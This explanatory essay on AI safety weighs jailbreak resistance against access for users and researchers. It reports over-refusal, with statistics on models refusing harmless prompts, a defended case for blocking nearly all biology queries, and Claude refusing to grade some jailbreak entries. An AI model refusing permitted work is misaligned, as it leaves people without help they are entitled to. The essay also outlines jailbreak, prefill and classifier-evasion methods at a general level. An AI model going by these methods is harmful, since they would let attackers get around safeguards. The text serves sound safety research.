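# The trade-off between jailbreak resistance and access for users and researchers

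## Jailbreaks, refusals and the two kinds of error

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep the models from helping with certain dangerous tasks, such as making chemical or biological weapons and breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer has tried to block. Developers respond with hardening, which is any measure meant to make jailbreaks succeed less often. A model that refuses more attackers also tends to refuse more requests from students, nurses and security engineers, and it may be harder for outsiders to study.

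### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks are crude, such as the very long prompts and erratic capitals mentioned in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic. The post also describes a public challenge in which the most successful entrants wrote in cipher, used role-play or replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes all of these in one form. The attacker takes a request P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T and sends T(P). A judge, usually another program, then decides whether the reply fulfils P. The judge sees the original request rather than the disguised version, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

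The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that obtain the blocked help, so it depends on the judge that scores the attempts as well as on the model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators (2026)* notes that a judge's false positives inflate the measured rate. The paper also counts a partly successful attack as a success, which other tests may not do.

A single forbidden answer may be of little use to the person who gets it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's post, sets out what a model would have to do to raise a non-expert to expert level in weapons work. It would have to be reliably accurate, since a non-expert cannot check the answers, and it would have to give specific, detailed help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up. A universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that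 unlocks most or all of the blocked requests in a domain, meets these conditions and in effect removes the model's safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks only one request, so the attacker has to start again on the next.

Researchers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. In Anthropic's first trial, a jailbreak had to obtain detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, require a success rate above 75% in at least one of the domains they test. By that standard, they found many universal jailbreaks in some developers' flagship models in July 2026 and none in others.

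Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak below universal ones. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, while minor ones only unlock answers to requests that were probably harmless and that the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores jailbreaks on their breadth, how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work they take to use, and how easily someone could find them.

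Such gradings matter because people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak. A developer has an interest in the answer, which is one reason for others to help write the scale.

### Protection in the weights and around them

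A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Safety training changes the weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests or redirects them. The other main protection is outside the model, where a separate detector called a safeguard classifier checks the conversation, or the model's internal activity, to determine whether to block it. Developers commonly train these detectors on examples generated from written rules. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, a category that covers chemical weapons.

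Safety training adds little computation each time the model runs, but Xu and colleagues observe that each new model needs its own. A filter uses extra computing power on every exchange, but its developer can rewrite the rules and retrain it without changing the model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model's weights gets the effects of its safety training but not the filters.

Trained refusals and classifiers also look different to the user. A trained refusal is an ordinary reply from the model, whereas a classifier may cut an answer off partway or trigger a fallback, in which the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

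Most large developers now use both. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes this as defence-in-depth, meaning safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, it does less damage. But wrongful refusals can also add up across layers, because if each of two layers can block a request alone, a harmless request has to get past both.

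### One threshold, two errors

A safeguard can fail by allowing harmful help or by blocking a harmless or legitimate request. Researchers call it over-refusal when a system declines such a request. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a safeguard flags.

Many detectors score each exchange and block it if the score passes a threshold. The table uses invented figures for a detector that scored 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges on a scale from 0 to 1.

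| Block if the score is above | Harmful exchanges let through (of 100) | Harmless exchanges blocked (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 900 |

Only the detector's threshold changes between rows. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 25 more harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 8 more harmless ones, which seems worthwhile. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 stops one more harmful exchange and wrongly blocks another 750 harmless ones.

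Engineers plot the share of harmful cases a detector catches against the share of harmless cases it flags, which gives a curve. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains that a detector at one end flags nothing, so it raises no false alarms but misses every harmful case, while one at the other end catches every harmful case by flagging everything, including all the harmless ones. He gives the example of a rule that classifies anything with a large red nose as a clown, which identifies every clown but also misclassifies Rudolph the reindeer.

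Changing the threshold moves a developer along the curve, reducing one kind of error but increasing the other. A better method shifts the curve, so the developer can reduce one kind without increasing the other, or reduce both. Suppose a second detector also lets through 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges but blocks only 5 of the 10,000 harmless ones, a result that the detector in the table, which blocks 38, could not match at any threshold.

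Developers do both, and it can be hard to tell from an announcement which they have done. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. It expected to block more harmless requests and miss fewer attacks, which is a move along the curve.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it, and it credits the drop to the classifier getting better at distinguishing harmless from risky questions. That would shift the trade-off itself, but the drop alone cannot establish it, since a looser threshold would also reduce fallbacks. Readers would also need to know how many harmful requests now get through, and in the announcement Anthropic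 says only that the classifier still generally triggers on them.

The cleaner test holds one error rate fixed and measures the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of competing classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compared how many recorded jailbreaks got past each one. With refusal rates equal, a lower attack success rate indicates a better detector.

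One detector, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the alternatives did, although all had the same refusal rate on general conversation. Two safeguards with the same average refusal rate can therefore block chemists' harmless requests at quite different rates.

Other researchers plot both errors together. *TERM (2026)* does this for its own method and seven rival defences on three models, and reports that its method has the strongest defence and the lowest over-refusal on all three. These results come from the method's inventors under their own test conditions, but this is the right way to compare defences.

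### When harm is rare

Even with a low false positive rate, nearly every block can be a mistake. *Base rate neglect in computer science education (2022)* notes that people make fewer errors on this kind of problem when they work with counts instead of percentages, so the invented example below uses counts.

Suppose users have 10 million exchanges with a model, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones. If its false positive rate is 0.38%, it also blocks about 38,000 harmless exchanges, or 400 for every harmful one it catches. A second classifier that catches the same 95 but has a false positive rate of 0.05% blocks about 5,000 harmless exchanges, or roughly 53 for every harmful one. The second classifier is far better for users, but more than 98% of its blocks are still wrong. Anthropic's researchers have reported rates of about this size for real classifiers, although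 Sharma and colleagues measured an increase in refusals and Cunningham and colleagues measured the share of all queries flagged.

The cause is the base rate, the proportion of exchanges that are harmful to begin with. Write π for that proportion, s for the share of harmful exchanges caught and q for the false positive rate. The share of blocks that are right is then

πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

For this to reach one half, s/q must be at least (1 − π)/π. In the example, the detector would have to be at least 99,999 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one. The better classifier is only 1,900 times as likely. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall (2026)*, a paper on predicting rare violence, states this limit as a theorem that applies to any yes-or-no classifier, including human judgement. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would add only 5 correct blocks to the existing 95, so reaching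 one half would require a much lower false positive rate.

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that guards who got mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all. A classifier that blocks automatically acts on every alarm, so users, rather than guards, bear the consequences of its mistakes.

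The ratio of wrong to right blocks depends on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench (2026)*, a test of systems that monitor language models, cites a rate of roughly 8% for malicious queries in real deployments, under a definition of harm much broader than weapons work. If 800,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, the classifier with the 0.38% rate would correctly block 760,000 of them and wrongly block about 35,000 harmless exchanges. Wrong blocks far outnumber right ones when safeguards target rare, extreme misuse.

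A developer may reasonably accept the 38,000 wrong blocks in biology. If each one wastes five minutes of someone's time, the total is about 3,200 hours, less than two years of one person's work. That is a small loss compared with even a small chance of helping to cause a biological attack. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

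The argument has weak points. Five minutes is a poor estimate of the loss when the blocked person is developing a vaccine. A block averts harm only if the attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere, and Timm and colleagues warn that people stopped by one model could turn to another. The number of wrongful blocks for each additional harmful exchange caught also rises steeply as the detector gets stricter. If the detector in the table lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, it would catch 3 more of the 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly block another 112,000 of the 10 million.

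The 95% figure also needs careful interpretation, because attackers look for the other 5%. Suppose a plan requires eight forbidden answers and each request has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that all eight get through on the first attempt is about 1 in 26 billion. But attackers can retry, and with a universal jailbreak the chances are no longer independent, because the method that gets one request past the classifier also works for the others.

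### What access means, and for whom

For ordinary users, access means getting an answer to an everyday question from the model they chose. In its biology update, Anthropic aimed to reduce wrong blocks, including those on questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Each wrong block is a small loss, and falling back to a weaker model often makes it smaller, since that model may answer such questions well.

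Professionals in sensitive fields are in a harder position because their normal work resembles misuse. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks using the same methods as criminal hackers. Anthropic says the context of this kind of security work, meaning who is doing it and under what authorisation, separates legitimate cases from harmful ones.

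Better classifiers can help only up to a point. If a hired tester and a criminal send the same words, no detector that reads only those words can tell them apart. The usual answer is vetted access, a programme that gives approved people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. Vetting adds information about the person that the text of the request cannot provide.

People who study models need to see how a model behaves, including when it behaves badly. Some do red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards in order to measure and improve them. Some use prefill, which means writing the opening of the model's reply and letting it continue. Xu and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the investigator sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to the weights and internal workings. A safeguard can obstruct this work by blocking a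 request or by making a technique unavailable. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can also make its behaviour in a test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

People without such access rely largely on system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The figures in these cards need careful reading, partly because some are calculated per exchange and others per session.

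Developers also use helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. These models show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and they can produce harmful examples for training classifiers. Ordinary models sometimes refuse even to grade jailbreak attempts. Anthropic used Claude to grade entries in its public jailbreaking challenge and later found that Claude had refused to grade about 1% of them, and 10% of those for one of the eight questions.

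## How safety training teaches a model to refuse

A model that has learned only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. Developers train it to decline them by showing it examples, scoring its replies and attacking it to find harmful requests it still follows. At each stage, the model can also learn to refuse requests that only look harmful.

### From examples to refusals

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to reproduce a set of example replies. The developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

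L = α Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a).

Here x_h is a harmful prompt, y_r a refusal, x_b a harmless prompt and y_a a helpful answer. The penalty ℓ grows as the model gives the desired reply a lower probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count, and at α = 1 the model learns only from refusals.

Developers then train the model on preferences or rewards. To teach refusal, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so that it learns to favour the refusal over the harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

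Training on a safety score alone can teach a model to refuse too much, because a bare refusal always counts as safe. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw this in early training runs that used only harmful prompts and a safety score. The score soon reached its maximum, the replies got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless prompts too. The team then added harmless prompts with a separate score for helpfulness.

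Developers also attack the model and train it on what they find. Kim and colleagues collected 2,000 harmful prompts for reinforcement learning, 800 of which came from an automated search for prompts that their partly trained model was vulnerable to. Developers can also protect against prefill, where an attacker writes the start of the model's reply. They put a short agreeable opening before the refusal in each training example, so that the model learns to refuse even when its reply begins by agreeing.

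### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two sets of prompts became the standard tests of over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues released OR-Bench in 2024, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a subset of hard prompts. They had language models write harmful prompts, rewrite them into harmless ones that still sounded toxic, and keep those that models would probably refuse.

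Later models do well on the ordinary versions. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights). Before any extra hardening, they refused 6% to 10% of the XSTest prompts and 2% to 8% of those from OR-Bench. Models do worse on the hard subset, where *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) raised compliance from 57.3% to 82.6% without reducing safety. The method adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. All these results come from research on particular models and are a poor guide to how often current flagship models refuse.

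Both tests have become less useful over time. Kim and colleagues trained on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and evaluated on XSTest, because a model's score on a test means less after training on similar prompts. The labels are also open to dispute. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which nearly half of the OR-Bench prompts counted as harmful under different criteria, which would make refusing them correct.

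### What four defences cost

XSTest and OR-Bench remain useful for measuring the damage that a defence does. Lu and colleagues applied four defences to the same three models:

- supervised fine-tuning on refusals;
- DPO, with refusals preferred to harmful answers;
- gradient ascent, which trains the model to make harmful answers less likely;
- circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal representation of harmful content so that it can no longer continue with it.

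They then ran three published attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The table gives the results, in percentages, for one of these attacks, ActorAttack, on two of the models. The last row is the researchers' own method.

| Added training | Llama 3 8B: attacks that succeed | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks that succeed | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused |
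|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 76.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5 | 27.2 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 29.3 |
| DPO | 17.5 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 38.0 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 38.0 | 58.4 | 67.7 |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 23.6 | 36.0 | 15.5 | 20.6 | 34.0 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 10.4 | 5.3 |

Every defence reduced attack success and increased over-refusal, but some increased over-refusal much more than others for the same reduction in attack success. On Qwen, the DPO and gradient ascent models both let through 38% of the attacks, but the gradient ascent model refused 67.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the DPO model refused only 11.7%. Supervised fine-tuning also reduced general ability. On the third model, Mistral 7B, it lowered the score on a coding test from 34.8% to 27.4%.

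X-Boundary starts from circuit breaking and adds a term to the training objective that separates the model's representations of refusals from those of harmless requests near the boundary. Another term keeps its representations of safe text close to what they were. On Llama, the method stopped as many ActorAttack attempts as circuit breaking and left the OR-Bench refusal rate unchanged. But Llama's refusals rose from 13.7% to 28.7% on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts. On Mistral, the XSTest refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 19.2%, while ActorAttack's success rate fell from 70.0% to 16.0%.

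The training dialogues and ActorAttack come from the same earlier paper, which probably makes that attack easier to resist than an unfamiliar one. The other two attacks also became much less successful, so the protection extends beyond ActorAttack. But all three attacks predate X-Boundary, and attackers who knew about it might do better.

Other defences have made far worse trade-offs. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that RepBlend cut attack success on Llama 3 8B to 4.42% but left the model refusing 81.75% of the harmless prompts in the paper's test.

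### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

Xue and colleagues trace the problem to what they call refusal triggers. A training example might ask for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as satisfied customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the example pairs the whole request, including "can you help me" and "create a video", with a refusal. The training objective doesn't identify which part justified the refusal, so the model may come to associate the whole request with refusing.

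To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for opening one legally. They checked that GPT-4o would answer the cleaned prompts, then tested them on an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 (one that rarely refuses) before and after safety training.

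The model refused 3.6% of the cleaned prompts before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. With α set to 0.2, which gave harmless examples most of the weight, it still refused 71.4%. The researchers then rewrote the cleaned prompts in three steps, each less like the original, and at the third step the refusal rate with α = 0.2 fell to 45.4%.

This is good evidence that refusals spread to harmless requests that resemble the training data. But the rewritten prompts also became shorter and vaguer, so similarity may not explain the whole decline. In a separate test on Llama 2, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of ordinary user questions with those of the triggers. The questions it refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered were.

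Based on this account, one possible remedy is to use the cleaned prompts as the harmless half of the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the percentages for the uncensored Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

| Harmless training data | Everyday questions refused | School maths refused | Hard OR-Bench refused | SorryBench: harmful requests answered | HEx-PHI: harmful requests answered |
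|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Cleaned prompts | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

With Alpaca the model refused nearly all of the school maths problems, and with the cleaned prompts it refused almost none. Xue and colleagues write that their data brings refusals below the starting level, but their figures for this model are above that level on all five harmless test sets. Some of the improvement also came with a loss of safety, as the share of SorryBench requests that the model answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The loss was larger with reinforcement learning, which cut refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts from 98.5% to 57.1% but raised the share of SorryBench requests answered from 8.2% to 25.3%.

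These tests are also fairly mild. The harmful requests in the table are undisguised. In a further experiment on Llama 2, the researchers used prefill attacks, but they did not design any attack with their new training data in mind. They scored replies by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an unhelpful reply without such a phrase still counts as a successful attack.

### Refusal as a direction

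As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal.

The usual way to find such a direction is to take the difference of means. Let H be a set of harmful prompts, B a set of harmless ones, and h(x) the activations at a chosen layer for prompt x. Then

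r = (1/|H|) Σ_{x in H} h(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x in B} h(x).

The vector r points from the model's average activation on harmless prompts to its average activation on harmful ones. Researchers can push activations along r to make refusal more likely, or remove their component along r to make it less likely. Both methods take little compute because they need no retraining, but they affect harmful and harmless prompts alike. A uniform push therefore reduces either harmful answers or needless refusals while increasing the other, much as moving a classifier's threshold does.

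One explanation for over-refusal is that the model misclassifies some harmless prompts as harmful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of three open models, using 100 malicious and 100 harmless prompts. The classifiers separated the two kinds well, but when given OR-Bench prompts that the models had wrongly refused, they labelled them malicious.

Another possibility is that the classifiers learned to recognise a coming refusal instead of harm, since the models had refused all the malicious prompts in the experiment and answered all the harmless ones. In that case, they would label the OR-Bench prompts as malicious just because the models were about to refuse them.

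LLM-VA identifies two directions at each layer of a model. One, v_b, separates harmless from harmful prompts, and the other, v_a, separates prompts the model answers from those it refuses. The two were almost at right angles in all 12 models tested. The paper concludes that a model's decision to answer is largely independent of its assessment of the request, which would explain why models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

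That conclusion may be too strong, since safety-trained models do refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. The harmless prompts in this analysis came from a collection made to test over-refusal, where harm and refusal coincide less often than in everyday use. This could widen the angle.

### Linking the answer to the safety judgement

LLM-VA changes the weights so that the answer direction follows the harmlessness direction. For a weight matrix W in a chosen layer, the new matrix is

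W′ = W + ((σ_a/σ_b) W v_b − W v_a) v_aᵀ,

where σ_a and σ_b measure how widely activations spread along the two directions. Since v_a has length one, multiplying through gives W′v_a = (σ_a/σ_b) W v_b. The layer's output along the answer direction now equals its former output along the harmlessness direction, apart from scale. A prompt that the layer represents as harmless pushes the model towards answering, and one that it represents as harmful pushes it towards refusing. Changing one layer alters what later layers receive, so the researchers find the directions again and repeat the update, up to 30 times.

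They tried this on models with 3 to 15 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. On average, attack success fell by 18.5% and over-refusal by 22.0%. Which of the two mainly improved depended on the model's original behavior. Mistral 7B, which originally answered 81% of the harmful prompts and refused 29% of the harmless ones, mainly became safer. Llama 3.1 8B, which originally answered 7% of the harmful prompts and refused 53% of the harmless ones, mainly became more willing to answer.

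The evidence for these gains is thin. The researchers chose prompts on which models tended to fail and kept 50 from each of four datasets for the final test, so one prompt changes a dataset's result by two percentage points. They ran each experiment once. Results on other test sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench, varied between models. The modified models also kept only about 92% of their mathematical performance.

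LLM-VA took its attack prompts from an existing dataset and did not adapt them to the defence. It notes that the method could create a new weakness, because if the model's willingness to answer depends on its internal safety judgement, an attacker can defeat the defence by making a harmful request look harmless to the model.

### Whether reasoning removes the trade-off

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that first works out what a request is for might be able to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Experiments so far suggest that reasoning improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

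Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety. They used harmful prompts, harmless prompts and ambiguous ones from OR-Bench, with separate rewards for safety and helpfulness. They measured safety with four kinds of attack on the 400 harmful tasks of HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test, and over-refusal with XSTest. Their model balanced safety and over-refusal better than models trained on the same prompts without reasoning, and better than some defended models with 8 billion parameters. It also used more reasoning on ambiguous prompts.

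They adapted one attack, GCG, to the defence. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a harmful reply likely, and it normally targets the start of the answer. They targeted the start of the reasoning instead. Attacking the final answer through the reasoning would have required too much computing power, so the test does not cover the strongest version of the attack.

Two of the same researchers were later more sceptical. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that reasoning only partly reduces over-refusal because it is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The models rarely considered how to carry out the request, and when they did, their final answers tended to become harmful too. Because all the prompts were harmful, the experiment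 is stronger evidence of how the models handle dangerous ideas than of why they refuse harmless requests.

The proposed remedy, SEAR, rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. The idea is that a model can distinguish ambiguous requests from dangerous ones more accurately if it can think through the dangerous interpretation and then return to safe reasoning.

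A single combined reward for the whole reply did not work. The model learned to give safe answers much more easily than it learned harmful reasoning, so its reasoning kept growing more harmful after its answers were safe, and its answers to harmless prompts got worse. Kim and Kumar solved this by applying each reward only to its own part of the text.

The evaluation of SEAR measured how often the model resisted two attacks, GCG and PAIR (in PAIR, another model keeps rewriting the request), and how often it complied with harmless prompts from XSTest and two other sets. The two rates were combined into a score from 0 to 1. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained from the same starting point but rewarded only for its answer, and 0.909 for a larger reasoning model from the earlier project, with 7 billion parameters.

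The combined score alone does not show how much each kind of error fell. It is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared defence and compliance rates, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures, or perfect defence with 85% compliance. Kim and Kumar also plot the two rates separately, and on that graph SEAR has the best balance of the models they compared.

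Another test used prefill attacks on the reasoning. A model with its refusals removed wrote several sentences of harmful reasoning, and the model under test had to continue from there. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's final answers received an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained on the answer reward and 0.610 for Qwen3 1.7B, an open model without this training. This attack does target reasoning, but SEAR was trained for this situation. The method has a further drawback for developers who show users the model's reasoning, because the reasoning may itself contain harmful material.

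### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed what it trains its models to judge in safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts asking for the same specifications for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse, reacted to the apparent intent, giving full details when the prompt read like an engineering problem and refusing when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

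Safe completions, the method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judge the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply the reward

reward = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however useful it is. A curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. The helpfulness score also credits good alternatives, so the model has a reason to explain and redirect when it cannot answer.

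OpenAI revised its rules to match. For advice about wrongdoing, the main question became whether the reply would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a general overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. It must still refuse a user who states an intention to cause harm.

The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in the type of safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained to give safe completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent. On clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, the two versions were about equally safe overall, though the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. It scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal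 the lowest mark and a refusal with safety information a higher one.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's reply more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways. With safe-completion training, unsafe replies were also less severe, and answers to biology prompts in a separate test were equally safe and more helpful.

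These results support the claim that safe completions improve both sides of the trade-off in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the prompts were sampled from ChatGPT traffic rather than designed to defeat the new training. Conventional refusal rates are also a poor measure of a system that often gives part of an answer.

The approach has spread beyond one company's models. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had reported a similar preference for safe and more helpful replies in training Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and is designed to make the refusals more useful.

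A more useful refusal can still withhold what a legitimate user needs. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5 the engineering version of the pyrogen question, it declined to provide currents or battery types, but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers. o3 would have given a licensed fireworks technician the answer.

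## How classifiers around a model block jailbreaks

Classifiers around a model can block jailbreaks that get past its safety training. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 and had rebuilt them by January 2026. They are a useful case because Anthropic has published figures for their robustness, refusals and compute use.

### From written rules to a filter

The constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that divides content into forbidden and permitted categories. For a version limited to chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues forbade help with acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. A much longer list described permitted content, from the chemistry of cooking to wastewater treatment. It included crimes outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier was meant to block only help with chemical weapons,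 and the model's own training had to handle other crimes.

A helpful-only model generates training data from the rules by writing requests in each category and answering them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden request in another language or inside a role-play. They also add harmless material from contractors.

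The list of permitted topics also helps the classifier stop attacks. Adding examples generated from it improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained other harmless text. This is probably because the researchers set the blocking threshold by capping false positives. A classifier that mistakes schoolwork for weapons work reaches the cap at a threshold that still lets many attacks through.

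The first system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's message. The output classifier scored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) as the model wrote it, and the system cut the answer off if the score passed the threshold.

The output classifier therefore has to judge an answer from its opening, although its training labels apply to whole answers. If z_t is its raw score after t tokens and σ converts a score into a probability, the training uses

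p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max_{τ ≤ t} σ(z_τ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. At first each position counts separately, which keeps training stable. Later the highest score so far decides. That matches how the filter works in use, since one high score ends the answer and lower scores afterwards cannot bring it back.

By the time the output classifier stops an answer, the user has already seen part of it. Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts and found 117 in which the classifier stopped the answer but the part already visible was harmful.

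### What the first version blocked and refused

For the automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. It reported in February 2025 that 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed to get harmful answers even from a helpful-only model, so the 86% is not a typical attacker's success rate. The set also included attacks designed to get past classifiers, which makes the drop more impressive.

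In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic describes this rise as not statistically significant. The sample was too small to distinguish the two refusal rates with confidence, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. Classifiers can only add refusals, so if both versions handled the same conversations, the 19 extra refusals are very probably real and only the long-run increase is uncertain. Treating them as independent events gives a rough 95% range of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points for that increase.

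Block rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the subject. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations that Sharma and colleagues collected from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so some of the errors come from a small model failing to follow advanced chemistry.

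Classifiers that cover more forbidden topics produce more false positives. The 0.38-point figure is for the version that covered only chemical weapons. A version that used the same improved method but covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. To see where this comes from, let N be the number of tokens in the average input and M the number in the average output. Let a be the price of having the classifiers' smaller model read a token, and b and c the prices of having the guarded model read and write one. Then

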